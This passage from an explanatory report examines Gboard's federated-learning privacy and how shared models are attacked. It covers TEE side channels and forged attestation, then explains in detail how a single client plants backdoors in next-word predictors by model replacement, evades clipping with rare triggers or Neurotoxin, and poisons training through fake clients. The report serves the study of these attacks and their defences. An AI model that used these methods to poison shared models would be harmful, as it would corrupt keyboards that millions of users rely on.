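
At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ln(1/δ) is about 23.03, so ε is about 4.7 (0.215 + 4.45) for the new model and about 8.3 (0.641 + 7.68) for the old one. Because most of ε comes from the square-root term, cutting ρ to a third reduces ε by less than half. Google used a tighter conversion to get ε = 8.9 for the 2022 Spanish model, and the same conversion would lower the two English figures to about 4.3 and 7.8.

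The new model's guarantee is stronger than its ε of 4.7 suggests (e^4.7 is about 110), because that ε is calculated for a very small δ. DP-FTRL adds normally distributed noise, so ρ can be interpreted more concretely. One phone's data can shift the results by at most √(2ρ) standard deviations of the noise, which is 0.66 for the new model and 1.13 for the old one. An observer who wrongly flags 5% of the phones that did not take part could correctly identify at most 16% of those that did from the new model, compared with 30% from the old one. Both limits assume the observer knows everything except whether the phone in question took part.

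So far Google has used the new system for models with up to 10 million parameters, a modest increase from the 2023 Gboard models, which had up to 6.4 million. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models will require graphics processors inside the protected environment and faster communication between machines. The noise also matters more for larger models. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that language models still memorised text in federated training, and that larger models memorised more than smaller ones.

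### Attacks on the hardware

Because raw data now leaves the phone, the new system's safety depends on AMD and Intel processors, on the key service, and on outsiders who read the published programs. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found several weaknesses in these processors.

Some attacks need no physical access and use side channels, which are indirect clues such as running times and patterns of memory access. Google uses two TEE technologies, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025), in *SNPeek*, built a toolkit that measures such leaks in SEV-SNP, and Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *TDXRay*, studied TDX. The attacker in this kind of study controls the host machine's software, as a cloud operator does, and watches the protected program from outside.

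The chipmakers' guarantees generally exclude side channels, so the developers of each program must prevent them. According to Google's summary of *SNPeek*, the loss of privacy depends heavily on the program and its environment. A language model is a plausible target because it looks up a different row of its word table for each typed word. Daly and colleagues acknowledge side channels as a limitation but report no measurements of how much their training program leaks.

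Other attacks require someone to open the server. KU Leuven reported that the researchers behind Battering RAM built a device for less than 50 euros and used it to extract data from protected servers. Intel (2025) confirms that the attack can read and change memory that its older SGX technology is supposed to protect. Battering RAM works only on DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, which a different group disclosed in October 2025, extends physical attacks to the newer DDR5 memory. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), and the researchers obtained secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker must also control the server's operating system.

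A stolen attestation key is especially damaging for a system like Google's. Its holder can make an ordinary computer look like a genuine TEE running the published program. If the key service accepted the forgery, it would give the attacker the keys to the uploads, and the attacker could read the text without running the training program. Differential privacy would not help, because it protects only what the program releases.

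Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, reached a similar result without touching the hardware. Their attack works on AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, and requires full control of the host, including the ability to replace its firmware. It extracts the secret from which the processor derives its attestation keys. The attacker can then forge an attestation report for any firmware version, so a rule that accepts only recent firmware would not detect the forgery. Daly and colleagues use SEV-SNP but do not specify the processor generation, so the attack may not apply to their machines.

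Sources disagree about whether physical attacks count as failures. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that they are outside the scope of SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigations. Intel takes the same position on scope in *TEE.fail* (2025). Schneier on Security objects that physical access is exactly the threat that such hardware is supposed to resist. This objection matters for Gboard because Google, whose access to the data the system is meant to restrict, has the easiest physical access to the servers.

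### Whether users are better off

How much the new system improves privacy depends on the attacker. A curious employee with ordinary access to the old server might have been able to read individual updates if internal controls had failed, at least for models without secure aggregation. In the new system, the same employee would see only encrypted files. Breaking in remotely is also harder than before, though side-channel research suggests that an attacker who controls the host could still learn something.

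A well-equipped attacker inside the data centre may have more to gain than before. The old server held updates only briefly and discarded them once combined, so an intruder could collect them only while the intrusion lasted. The new server stores millions of users' training text for days or weeks. An attacker who stole the keys could read the text itself, which reveals more than the updates did. The key service limits the damage by making keys expire, for example after 30 days, but Daly and colleagues describe the enforcement as best-effort.

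The public log improves on the older system, but it works only if people check it. Anyone can read the code and rebuild the software to confirm that it matches the fingerprints. Some inputs remain private, including settings that the operator supplies while the program runs and, in some cases, proprietary code that processes each user's data separately. An auditor therefore has to verify that the noise hides each user's contribution whatever those inputs contain. If a program had a flaw that nobody noticed before the phones uploaded their data, the key service would still release the keys, because the program would match the published policy.

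## Planting a backdoor in a shared next-word predictor

Google's changes to Gboard mainly limit what others can learn from a phone's contribution. But each phone also helps shape the shared model, so someone who controls one phone could try to make everyone else's keyboard suggest a particular word. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed that a single client could do this with a single update. For example, they made a model suggest "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is" or "Bing" after "search online using". These triggers are ordinary phrases that other people type, so the attacker doesn't need access to their phones.

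### Why poisoned data alone is not enough

The simplest attack is to fill one phone with sentences containing the phrase and let it train as usual. If 100 clients with equal weight take part in the round, the server divides this phone's change to the model by 100. The other 99 clients' updates are unlikely to move the model in the same direction, and updates from honest clients in later rounds overwrite what little remains. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this with one malicious client in one round, the model did not learn the backdoor.

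### Model replacement

Their solution was to send a much larger change. The attacker first trains a model X that contains the backdoor but otherwise works normally, then calculates what to send so that the server's average comes out as X. If G is the current shared model, Lᵢ is the model that client i has trained, and m clients have equal weight, the server computes

G(new) = G + (1/m) × Σᵢ (Lᵢ − G)

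For G(new) to equal X, the attacker has to submit

L = G + m × (X − G) − (sum of the other clients' changes)

The attacker does not know the last term. Late in training, however, the shared model already fits the patterns that clients have in common. The remaining changes reflect the quirks of each client's data and largely cancel out. The attacker can therefore leave out the last term and send

L ≈ G + m × (X − G)

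Suppose a parameter is 3.00, the attacker wants it to be 3.20, and 100 clients take part. Sending a change of +0.20 would move the average by only 0.002, so the attacker multiplies the change by 100 and sends +20. If the other 99 clients' changes add up to −0.5, the new value is 3 + (20 − 0.5)/100 = 3.195, just 0.005 short of the target. The attacker does the same for every parameter.

The right factor depends on how the server applies the average. In the researchers' image experiment, the server moved the model only a tenth of the way towards the average of ten clients, so the factor was 100 instead of 10. An attacker who does not know the factor can start low, raise it each round and check how well the backdoor works in the next shared model. A factor that is somewhat too small still works fairly well.

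### Making the update look normal

A change a hundred times too large is easy to spot if the server can see it. The attacker can reduce this risk by training X to minimise

α × (error on normal and backdoor examples) + (1 − α) × (how unusual the model looks)

The second term can use whatever measure the attacker expects the server to check, such as the model's distance from the shared model. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the attacker gives to the backdoor relative to avoiding detection. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this method constrain-and-scale. If the server checks only the size of the change, the attacker can scale the change up to the permitted limit. Several malicious clients can also divide the change among themselves. Attackers controlling five of the 100 clients in a round reached 50% accuracy on the backdoor while keeping each update at a normal size.

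The server can't reject every unusual model, because honest clients differ widely. In the image experiment, 28 of 100 honest clients submitted at least one model that did no better than guessing.

### What the first experiments found

For word prediction, Bagdasaryan and colleagues treated 83,293 users of the discussion site Reddit as clients, with an average of 247 posts each. For images, they divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients and taught the model to label certain cars, such as those with racing stripes, as birds.

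| | Word prediction | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Clients chosen per round | 100 | 10 |
| Backdoor accuracy just after one malicious update | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Share of clients needed in a repeated attack | 0.01% | 1% |
| Share needed with poisoned data alone | 2.5% | 20% |

The attack did not reduce accuracy on the main task. The researchers also planted ten word-prediction backdoors at once. Each reached at least 90% accuracy, and accuracy on the main task fell by less than 1%.

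The word-prediction column shows the share of clients an attacker needs to control for an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. A share of 0.01% is about eight clients, and the server would pick one of them about once in 100 rounds, so the attack can succeed with very few selections. The paper is inconsistent about how many clients the poisoned-data attack needs, since 2.5% is about 2,000 clients but the introduction gives 400. With either figure, model replacement needs at least 50 times fewer. The image result is narrower because the researchers tested each backdoor on rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs.

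How long a word backdoor lasted depended on the phrase and on when the attacker planted it. Even a weak backdoor, "like driving Jeep", stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted in the first rounds of training faded quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 of 10,000 tended to last.

These results came from a server that accepted updates of any size. In a separate test with 1,000 clients per round, the server clipped large updates and added noise. With these defenses, the attacker needed about 5% of the clients in the round, and five of the ten phrases required a larger change than the clipping limit allowed.

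### Is limiting the size of updates enough?

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues argued that clipping and adding a little noise could largely stop such attacks. In the example above, if the server clips any change larger than 1 down to 1, the attacker's +20 becomes +1 and moves the parameter by only 0.01.

The experiment used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker controlled one client in every round and wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones. In most rounds, at least 90% of updates from honest clients had a length below 2. Limiting updates to a length of 3 stopped the attack and barely affected normal accuracy. With a limit of 5, the attack still worked until the server added noise, though much less noise than a meaningful privacy guarantee would require.

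Sun and colleagues, most of them at Google, claimed only that clipping worked against the attacks known at the time. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) found it less effective for word prediction. When updates were clipped to a norm of 10, three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit data still had accuracies of about 62%, 60% and 70%. Adding a little noise lowered the first two only to 57% and 55%.

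The disagreement comes partly from the choice of trigger. Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs, so honest training could undo the backdoor. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) used inputs that honest clients rarely have. Wang and colleagues trained an image model to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and a word predictor to complete sentences about Athens with negative words.

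Rare triggers also help an attacker stay within a limit on update size. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed an update of length 53.3 for "pasta from Astoria is delicious", but only 26.7 when they replaced "is" with "tastes", a word about 800 times rarer on Reddit. Wang and colleagues had the attacker move its model back towards the shared one whenever the two differed too much during training. The update then stays within the server's limit, so clipping does not weaken it.

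With one malicious update every ten rounds, this attack got past all five defences tested, including clipping and weak noise. The tests covered photographs, digits and tweets, but not the word predictor. Stronger noise stopped the attack on the image model but reduced accuracy, especially on the rare planes. The attack also became weaker as more honest clients held correct examples.

Filtering had a different drawback. Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, never accepted an update from the honest clients who held correctly labelled photos of the planes. On a keyboard, a similar filter might ignore people who write in a minority dialect. A rare trigger also limits the attacker, because few people will ever type it.

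Wang and colleagues also prove that if adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors) can fool a model, then backdoored parameters exist for it. The proof requires a layer with at least as many neurons as there are examples in the data, and a small word predictor trained on millions of sentences falls far short of this. The proof also does not show that a client could steer training towards those parameters. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem of the danger to keyboards.

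### Making a backdoor last

A backdoor that gets past clipping may still fade before the company releases the model. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, reasoned that honest updates erase a backdoor when they change the same parameters. Most of the change in an honest round falls on a small share of the parameters. The attacker can identify these by comparing successive shared models, then plant the backdoor only in the others.

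The researchers tested this on a Reddit word predictor, with clipping in place. The triggers mentioned a racial group, and the backdoor completed the sentence with an insult. After 80 rounds of attack, they counted how long the backdoor's accuracy stayed above 50%:

| Length of trigger | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Three words | 78 rounds | 123 rounds |
| Two words | 54 rounds | 93 rounds |
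| One word | 32 rounds | 122 rounds |

The one-word result is notable because common words had been poor triggers. In another test, weak noise shortened the life of Neurotoxin's backdoor from 70 rounds to 41, but the ordinary attack's backdoor lasted only 13 rounds with the same noise.

The attacker was more powerful than its share of all updates suggests. It controlled one of the ten clients in each of those 80 rounds. If the server picks clients at random, an attacker would need about a tenth of all devices to do this. In a larger test with 100 clients per round, the backdoor lasted 154 rounds with Neurotoxin and 56 with the ordinary attack. By the same reasoning, the attacker in that test would need about 1% of all devices. Zhang and colleagues put its share at one in 2,000 because they counted updates from the whole training run, including the many rounds without the attacker.

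In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who participates less regularly. The attacker uses its own data to simulate the next few rounds of honest training, then chooses the update whose backdoor best survives them. On Reddit text, with ten clients per round, it contributed 50 updates at random points in the first 500 rounds. With clipping in place throughout, backdoor accuracy averaged 31% after the attacker's last update, compared with 11% for the older attack. Krum and a median of the updates stopped the attack, but both need access to individual updates.

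### Defences in 2025 and 2026

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, compared many of these attacks and defences under the same conditions, with 10% of clients malicious. Clipping reduced the success of a one-round replacement attack from 99.4% to zero on CIFAR-10. Clipping made much less difference when attackers took part repeatedly and did not scale up their updates. On handwritten characters, a rare-input attack succeeded 91.6% of the time without clipping and 93.8% with it.

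They also attacked a Reddit word predictor for 200 rounds, apparently without any defence. The backdoor worked more than 95% of the time and kept doing so for 200 rounds after the attack ended. But 10% of this population is more than 8,000 people, about a thousand times as many as in the 0.01% attack of 2018.

Dao and colleagues also found problems in the earlier research. The Neurotoxin experiments used the same data to train and test the backdoor, and the method's advantage depended on whether the malicious clients shared one dataset. How long backdoors last remains poorly documented. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) reviewed 19 studies of attacks by several cooperating clients, and 12 of the studies did not report what happened after the attackers stopped. Their experiments with image models also suggest that much of the reported progress came from using more attackers. Adding attackers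 raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting, while splitting a trigger among them, the supposed innovation, usually had a much smaller effect.

Noise can even help an attacker if the clients add it themselves. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that filters could spot malicious updates without noise, while adding the required random noise hid the updates but weakened the backdoor. Their attack avoids this trade-off by using noise that cancels when the updates are added together. If two malicious clients each want to contribute +2, one can send 2 + 50 = 52 and the other 2 − 50 = −48. Each number looks noisy, but the sum is still 4. Secure aggregation hides honest updates in the same way. The attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against six defences. It could not hide this way in Gboard's language models,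 because their noise is added after the server has combined the updates.

### Hiding updates and filtering them

BackFed's comparison assumes the server can see every update. Under secure aggregation, the server can neither recognise a malicious update nor trace it to a client. Zhang and colleagues say this is why deployed systems don't use filters that inspect individual updates.

In Gboard's 2023 system, the server relied on each phone to clip its own update. A phone running altered software could skip this step, and the server couldn't check because it saw only the sum of the updates.

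One solution is for each client to prove that its hidden update is within the limit. *RoFL* (2021) describes such a system. For each parameter change w, the client picks a random number r and sends a commitment

C = g^w × h^r

Here g and h are public elements of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work backwards to the exponents. The random r hides w, and the client cannot later pretend that it committed to a different value. Multiplying two commitments gives

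g^(w₁ + w₂) × h^(r₁ + r₂)

This is a commitment to the sum, so the server can check that the total it receives matches the individual commitments. The client also sends a zero-knowledge proof that every w lies within a fixed range, which convinces the server of this without revealing anything else. Another proof covers the sum of the squares, and therefore the length of the whole update.

The range proof is short. For 2²⁰ (about a million) parameters and a 16-bit range, the formula in *RoFL* gives 2 × (4 + 20) + 4 = 52 group elements. But the client still has to commit to every parameter. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) notes that the time to produce and check the proof grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which is a heavy burden for large models on phones.

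In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), clients commit separately to an update's direction and its length, and can prove that the direction vector has the standard length, apart from rounding. In *NOMAI* (2026), committee members hold secret shares of each gradient and together check it against a rule, such as a size limit, before adding it to the total.

All these methods can enforce the size limit that Sun and colleagues recommended without exposing anyone's update, but they don't stop attacks designed to stay within it. *Armadillo* (2025), another secure aggregation system that checks inputs, treats size limits as a practical first line of defence that more sophisticated attacks can evade. *RoFL* also supports proofs of more complicated properties of a single update. But Krum tests whether an update resembles everyone else's, which a client can't prove on its own.

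Trusted hardware is another way to avoid the conflict. In Google's 2026 system, the program inside the TEE computes and clips the updates itself, so a malicious phone cannot send a scaled-up update, although it can still upload invented text.

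## Testing whether poisoning works at the scale of a real product

In several of the attacks on word predictors, the attacker controlled a tenth of the clients in a round. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that most research on poisoning had assumed unrealistically powerful attackers. The leading attacks were designed for an attacker who controls up to 25% of clients, and the leading defences for one who controls up to 50%. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to reach 25%. The researchers, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, repeated the experiments with far fewer malicious clients and concluded that federated learning is "highly robust in practice", even with defences that need little computation.

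### Which attackers are realistic

They studied untargeted poisoning, in which the attacker tries to lower the model's overall accuracy instead of planting a backdoor. A company might do this to a competitor. They argue that a small loss could go unnoticed for a long time because the provider doesn't know how accurate the model would otherwise have been. *CARVY-FL* (2026) argues instead that untargeted attacks are relatively easy to detect and that backdoors are the more serious threat. Both can be right, depending on the size of the loss. If accuracy falls from 85% to 80%, the provider may think the task is hard. But a keyboard model that suggests nonsense would fail the company's tests before release, so the attack would waste the company's time without affecting its users.

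Shejwalkar and colleagues sort attackers by what they know and what they can do, and consider two types realistic. The first falsifies the training data on some devices before training starts and never sees the model. This does not require breaking into the training software, so the attacker might reach up to 0.1% of clients. The second fully controls its devices, sees every shared model they receive and can send any update. Taking over a device this completely is much harder, so the researchers put the limit at 0.01% of clients. Both limits are judgements based on surveys and discussions among experts.

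They support these limits with a rough estimate of what an attack would require. At about $25 for a cheap phone, buying 250 million would cost more than $6 billion, and the attacker would still have to gain root access to each one. Renting hijacked devices or hiding code in a popular app avoids the purchase, but the attacker must then evade anti-malware services and keep up with changes to the training software. A team able to do all this could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider who could alter the app on a tenth of all phones could probably control the server as well.

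### Four ways to combine updates

The experiments compared plain averaging with three robust rules. Suppose five clients each send an update for one parameter. The four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average 1.075, and the attacker sends −20.

| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Adds all five and divides by 5 | −3.14 |
| Norm bounding, limit 1.5 | Shrinks −20 to −1.5, then averages | 0.56 |
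| Trimmed mean, one from each end | Drops −20 and 1.4, then averages the other three | 0.97 |

Plain averaging lets the attacker reverse the direction of training. Norm bounding, or clipping, keeps the direction right in this case but roughly halves the progress. The trimmed mean removes almost all of the attacker's influence. Sending −1,000 would not help the attacker, because the server would discard that value too. However, the server has to estimate how many malicious updates to expect, because it drops that many values from each end.

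Multi-Krum accepts or rejects whole updates. If the server expects m malicious updates among n, it scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours. In the example, each update has two such neighbours. The score for 1.0 is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, the lowest of the five, while the attacker's is about 874. Krum would keep only the update with the lowest score, 1.0. Multi-Krum sets that update aside, repeats the procedure on the rest and averages all its picks. It must leave more than 2m + 2 updates unpicked, so five clients are too few. With 25 clients and two attackers, it can average up to 18 updates.

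Norm bounding limits the length of each update as a whole and needs only one pass over it. The trimmed mean sorts the values for each parameter separately, and real updates contain many parameters. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, about 12.5 million pairs in a round with 5,000 clients.

### What the experiments found

Shejwalkar and colleagues used three public datasets. They divided FEMNIST (handwritten characters) among 34,000 simulated clients, CIFAR10 (small photographs) among 1,000, and Purchase (shopping records) among 5,000. The server picked 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for each of the other two.

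To craft an update, the attacker changes the model's parameters to increase its errors on ordinary data, then enlarges the update as far as the server's rule for combining updates allows. Plain averaging sets no limit, so the attacker can multiply the update by 10²⁰. An attacker who can only falsify data mislabels the examples and adds noisy copies of them.

These are the accuracies under plain averaging:

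| Dataset | No attack | False data on 0.1% of clients | Crafted updates from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper reports FEMNIST losses inconsistently. These figures come from its introduction, but a later section gives losses of about 5 points for false data and 2 for crafted updates.

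With any of the three robust rules, both kinds of attack lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. The researchers also ran one test for 5,000 rounds to see whether damage would build up over time. With 0.1% of clients malicious, accuracy was unaffected under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than 5 points under norm bounding. When attackers controlled 10% of the FEMNIST clients, the trimmed mean did worse than norm bounding, although the trimmed mean in theory tolerates up to 25%. The researchers therefore question whether phones need anything more elaborate than norm bounding.

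Capping the amount of data each client could use stopped the false-data attacks in most cases. When clients could use at most 100 times the normal amount of data, the attacks had a negligible effect under the robust rules, but their effect under plain averaging depended on the dataset.

### How far "highly robust" holds

The results for plain averaging do not support such a strong conclusion. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves say that a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would be significant for a product, and the drop in their FEMNIST table is larger. They wrote in 2021 that plain averaging was the only rule real applications used.

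They attribute plain averaging's resistance to how the server picks clients. If it picks 50 at random and 0.01% of the population is malicious, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. Over the 500 rounds of the FEMNIST test, the server would receive two or three malicious updates on average. But they note that real systems may use up to 5,000 clients per round. In that case, 39% of rounds would include at least one attacker, and a single malicious update multiplied by 10²⁰ destroys the model. The experiments with 25 to 50 clients therefore make plain averaging look much safer than it would be in a large deployment.

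Their measure of damage also favours the defender. They recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that an attacker ruined halfway through training kept its best earlier score. This is reasonable if the provider saves old versions and notices the collapse, but less reassuring if attackers arrive every few rounds and the model never has time to become accurate.

Norm bounding does not have this weakness. A round with a hundred times as many clients contains about a hundred times as many malicious updates, but each has a hundredth of the weight and none can exceed the limit. The evidence for norm bounding should therefore apply to larger rounds better than the evidence for plain averaging. Gboard's newer models clip every update, although the 2023 system relied on the phones to do the clipping.

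The number of phones an attacker needs also depends on the size of the population. A share of 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each, before the attacker had altered any of them. But a keyboard maker trains separate models for different languages and countries, so an attacker who chooses a small language needs far fewer. For the Portuguese model, with 830,000 available phones, 0.01% is 83 phones, which would cost about $2,000.

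The percentage of clients an attacker controls can also understate the number of malicious updates. Each phone enforces Gboard's waiting time between rounds itself, so altered software could ignore it and volunteer for every round, unless the server had a way to recognise the phone.

The main evaluation did not cover backdoors. According to an appendix to the paper, false labels can plant a backdoor despite leading defences, though they do little to lower overall accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found that the same proportion of clients, 0.01%, was enough to plant a word-prediction backdoor by model replacement when the server did not limit updates. The findings on untargeted attacks therefore can't show that a keyboard is safe from someone who wants it to suggest a particular brand.

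For consortia, the case that poisoning is not a practical threat rests mostly on institutional safeguards. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested false data contributed by a small share of the customers or patients of 50 organisations and found no effect. They did not test crafted updates, because an outsider would have to stay inside a bank's or hospital's systems for a long time, and a dishonest member would risk breach of contract or prosecution. This is a good argument that such an attack is unlikely, but it does not show that the model would withstand one.

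### Fake clients

An attacker may not need to hijack anyone's phone. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) replied to the 2021 paper that one computer can run many simulated Android phones, each of which can register as a client. The attacker fully controls these fake clients and does not have to get past anyone's security software. The fake clients have no real user data, but the server sends them the shared model.

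Their attack needs nothing else. The attacker fills a second model with random parameters, which makes it useless, and every fake client tries to pull the shared model towards it. If w is the shared model and w′ the useless one, each fake sends

λ × (w′ − w)

where λ is a large number, a million by default. If a parameter is 3 in the shared model and 1 in the useless one, every fake client sends −2 million. The useless model stays the same throughout, so the fakes keep pulling towards the same point.

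In tests with 1,000 genuine clients, ten fake ones reduced a model trained with plain averaging to random guessing. With 100 fakes, accuracy on the Purchase dataset fell by 32 points under the trimmed mean. When the trimmed mean was combined with norm bounding, accuracy on a set of clothing images still fell by 17 points. These shares of fake clients are much larger than 0.01%. For Gboard, 1% of installations would be ten million fake phones, so the threat is more realistic for a small app.

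Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found a reason the robust rules had seemed to work so well. Earlier attacks often pushed a parameter up in one round and down in the next, which undid much of their own damage. In the new attack, the attacker picks a random direction for each parameter and pushes it that way in every round, so the pushes add up even if a robust rule shrinks each one.

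The attacker also adjusts the size of its fake updates to get past filters it knows nothing about. It checks how the shared model has changed over the last 50 rounds. If the parameters have moved in the attacker's chosen directions no more often than expected by chance, the server is probably rejecting the fake updates, so the attacker makes them smaller.

With 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, the attack raised the error rate on FEMNIST from about 26% to 95% under both norm bounding and Multi-Krum, and to 75% under the trimmed mean. On CIFAR10, 60 fake clients, 5% of the number of genuine ones, defeated every defence tested except Multi-Krum and a clustering method called FLAME. Xie and colleagues also designed a detector that looks for clients whose updates never change direction. The attacker evaded it by reversing a small share of the directions at random in each round, about 8%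 in one test.

Houmansadr, a co-author of the 2021 paper, later worked with Mozaffari and Choudhary on *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), which compares the cost of clients with real data to that of fake clients. The paper assumes that an attacker can buy control of a hijacked device, such as a traffic camera, for $1, and that one in 100 of these devices runs the target application. A client with real data therefore costs $100, while a fake client costs $1 because any hijacked device can serve as one.

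They also propose a mixed attack. The attacker hijacks a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data, and uses the generated images to craft better updates for the fakes. They tested it on CIFAR10 with norm bounding and 10% of clients malicious:

| Malicious clients | Assumed cost | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 52.5% |
| 1 hijacked, 110 fake | $111 | 49.5% |
| 5 hijacked, 106 fake | $500 | 44.8% |
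| 100 hijacked | $10,000 | 41.7% |

The price gap follows directly from the assumptions. The useful finding is that the attacker loses little by using fake clients, since the attack does almost as much damage with a handful of real clients as with a hundred.

### How device attestation raises the cost

Mozaffari and colleagues accept that Gboard and Apple's Siri keep out large numbers of fake clients, but say that applications built on third-party software may not. One way to keep them out is device attestation, which requires a phone to provide signed evidence that it is genuine and runs unmodified software before the server accepts it. The 2021 paper's example is SafetyNet, an Android service that Google has since replaced with Play Integrity.

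The server sends the app a random number. The app passes it to the attestation service, which checks the phone and returns a signed verdict that includes the number. The server verifies the signature, and the random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old verdict. These checks can rely on secret keys that manufacturers build into the phone's hardware. A simulated phone on a laptop has no such key, so it should fail a check that relies on one.

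With attestation, an attacker who could have run 100 fake clients on one computer needs 100 real phones, which cost $2,500 at the price above. Each phone also has to run altered training software without failing the check, which is meant to detect root access, among other things. Attestation does not verify what the owner types, so someone with 100 genuine phones can still train them on false text. It also offers little for cheap cameras and routers that have no protected keys.

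Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that production systems keep out fake accounts, and wrote that a provider facing millions of them should improve its attestation before deploying federated learning. Their low percentages are therefore reasonable for a keyboard app that is well protected against fake accounts, but not for every product that uses the same algorithm.

In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) try to avoid the problems of both fake and hijacked clients. In their scenario, malware spreads to genuine phones and then works without further instructions. Each infected phone computes an honest update and adds a fixed harmful change, which it scales using only the shared models it has received. The phones never contact each other or a central controller, so there is no suspicious traffic to detect. The attack got past eight defences. However, according to earlier research cited in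 *XFED*, a successful poisoning attack typically requires control of about 20% of all clients, which for Gboard would be 200 million phones. Removing the need for coordination makes the infected phones easier to manage, but the attacker still has to infect them.

### The 2025 benchmark

The largest comparison of defences is *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a test system called FLPoison. It covers 15 attacks and 17 defences on two image datasets, with data spread evenly or unevenly among the clients and with two training methods, for a total of 2,040 combinations. The averages show that a rule can work well against one kind of attack and poorly against another:

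| Rule | Accuracy under crafted updates, MNIST / CIFAR10 | Success of false-data attacks, MNIST / CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% / 57.2% | 76.7% / 57.9% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% / 65.4% | 75.6% / 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% / 61.8% | 69.2% / 62.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% / 64.6% | 32.5% / 8.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% / 72.0% | 18.8% / 46.3% |

The false-data attacks in the last column try to make the model give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker, and most of them plant backdoors. Multi-Krum reduced their success considerably, but norm bounding hardly did. On MNIST's handwritten digits, however, both Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean gave lower accuracy than plain averaging when attackers sent crafted updates.

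FLTrust did best against crafted updates. The server trains on a small, clean dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to its own. Mouri and colleagues object that collecting such data defeats the purpose of federated learning. The objection is weaker where suitable public data exists, but a keyboard maker would need text that represents all its users.

Most defences performed poorly when clients held different kinds of data, as phones and hospitals do. In that setting, FLTrust averaged about 80% accuracy under crafted updates, and the next best defence averaged about 66%.

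These results do not overturn the 2021 findings for phones, because the FLPoison tests are closer to a consortium. Every client took part in every round. In one set of tests, four of 20 clients were malicious, and in another the share rose from 10% to 48%. For consortiums, Shejwalkar and colleagues had relied on contracts and professional security. The benchmark suggests that if one of those safeguards fails, the common robust rules may not protect the model.

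For phones, the important range is still below 1% malicious clients, where the main evidence comes from the 2021 experiments. Xie and colleagues tested their persistent attack with 1% to 20% fake clients. A more informative test of the attack would use 0.01% to 0.1% malicious clients, thousands of clients per round and norm bounding, and would last as many rounds as it takes to train a real keyboard model.

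## Language models fine-tuned jointly with LoRA

A consortium can't rely on the low percentages of malicious clients that help protect a keyboard with a billion users, because one member of a group of ten is 10% of the clients. Consortia also tend to train larger models, and they usually exchange LoRA adapters instead of whole models. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of Llama 2 has about 6.7 billion parameters, while an adapter for it with an inner dimension, or rank, of 32 has only 16.8 million. At two bytes per parameter, a client uploads about 34 megabytes per round instead of 13 gigabytes.

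### Averaging two matrices separately

An adapter changes the model through BA, the product of its two thin matrices. In a widely used design called FedIT, the server averages the clients' B matrices, separately averages their A matrices, and multiplies the two averages. The result is generally not the average of the clients' BA products.

Suppose each matrix is a single number. One client sends B = 1 and A = 1, and another sends B = −1 and A = −1. Both products are 1, so each client's update would raise the same parameter by 1. But the B values average to 0, and so do the A values. The product of the averages is therefore 0, and the shared model does not change.

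For two clients with equal weight, the average of the products minus the product of the averages is

(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂) / 4

In the example, this is 2 × 2 / 4 = 1. The difference disappears if the clients have the same B or the same A. It is usually much smaller in practice, because all clients start each round from the same shared adapter and their adapters have little time to diverge. The server could average the products instead, but the result might not fit into an adapter of the original size, because ten products of rank 16 can add up to a matrix of rank 160.

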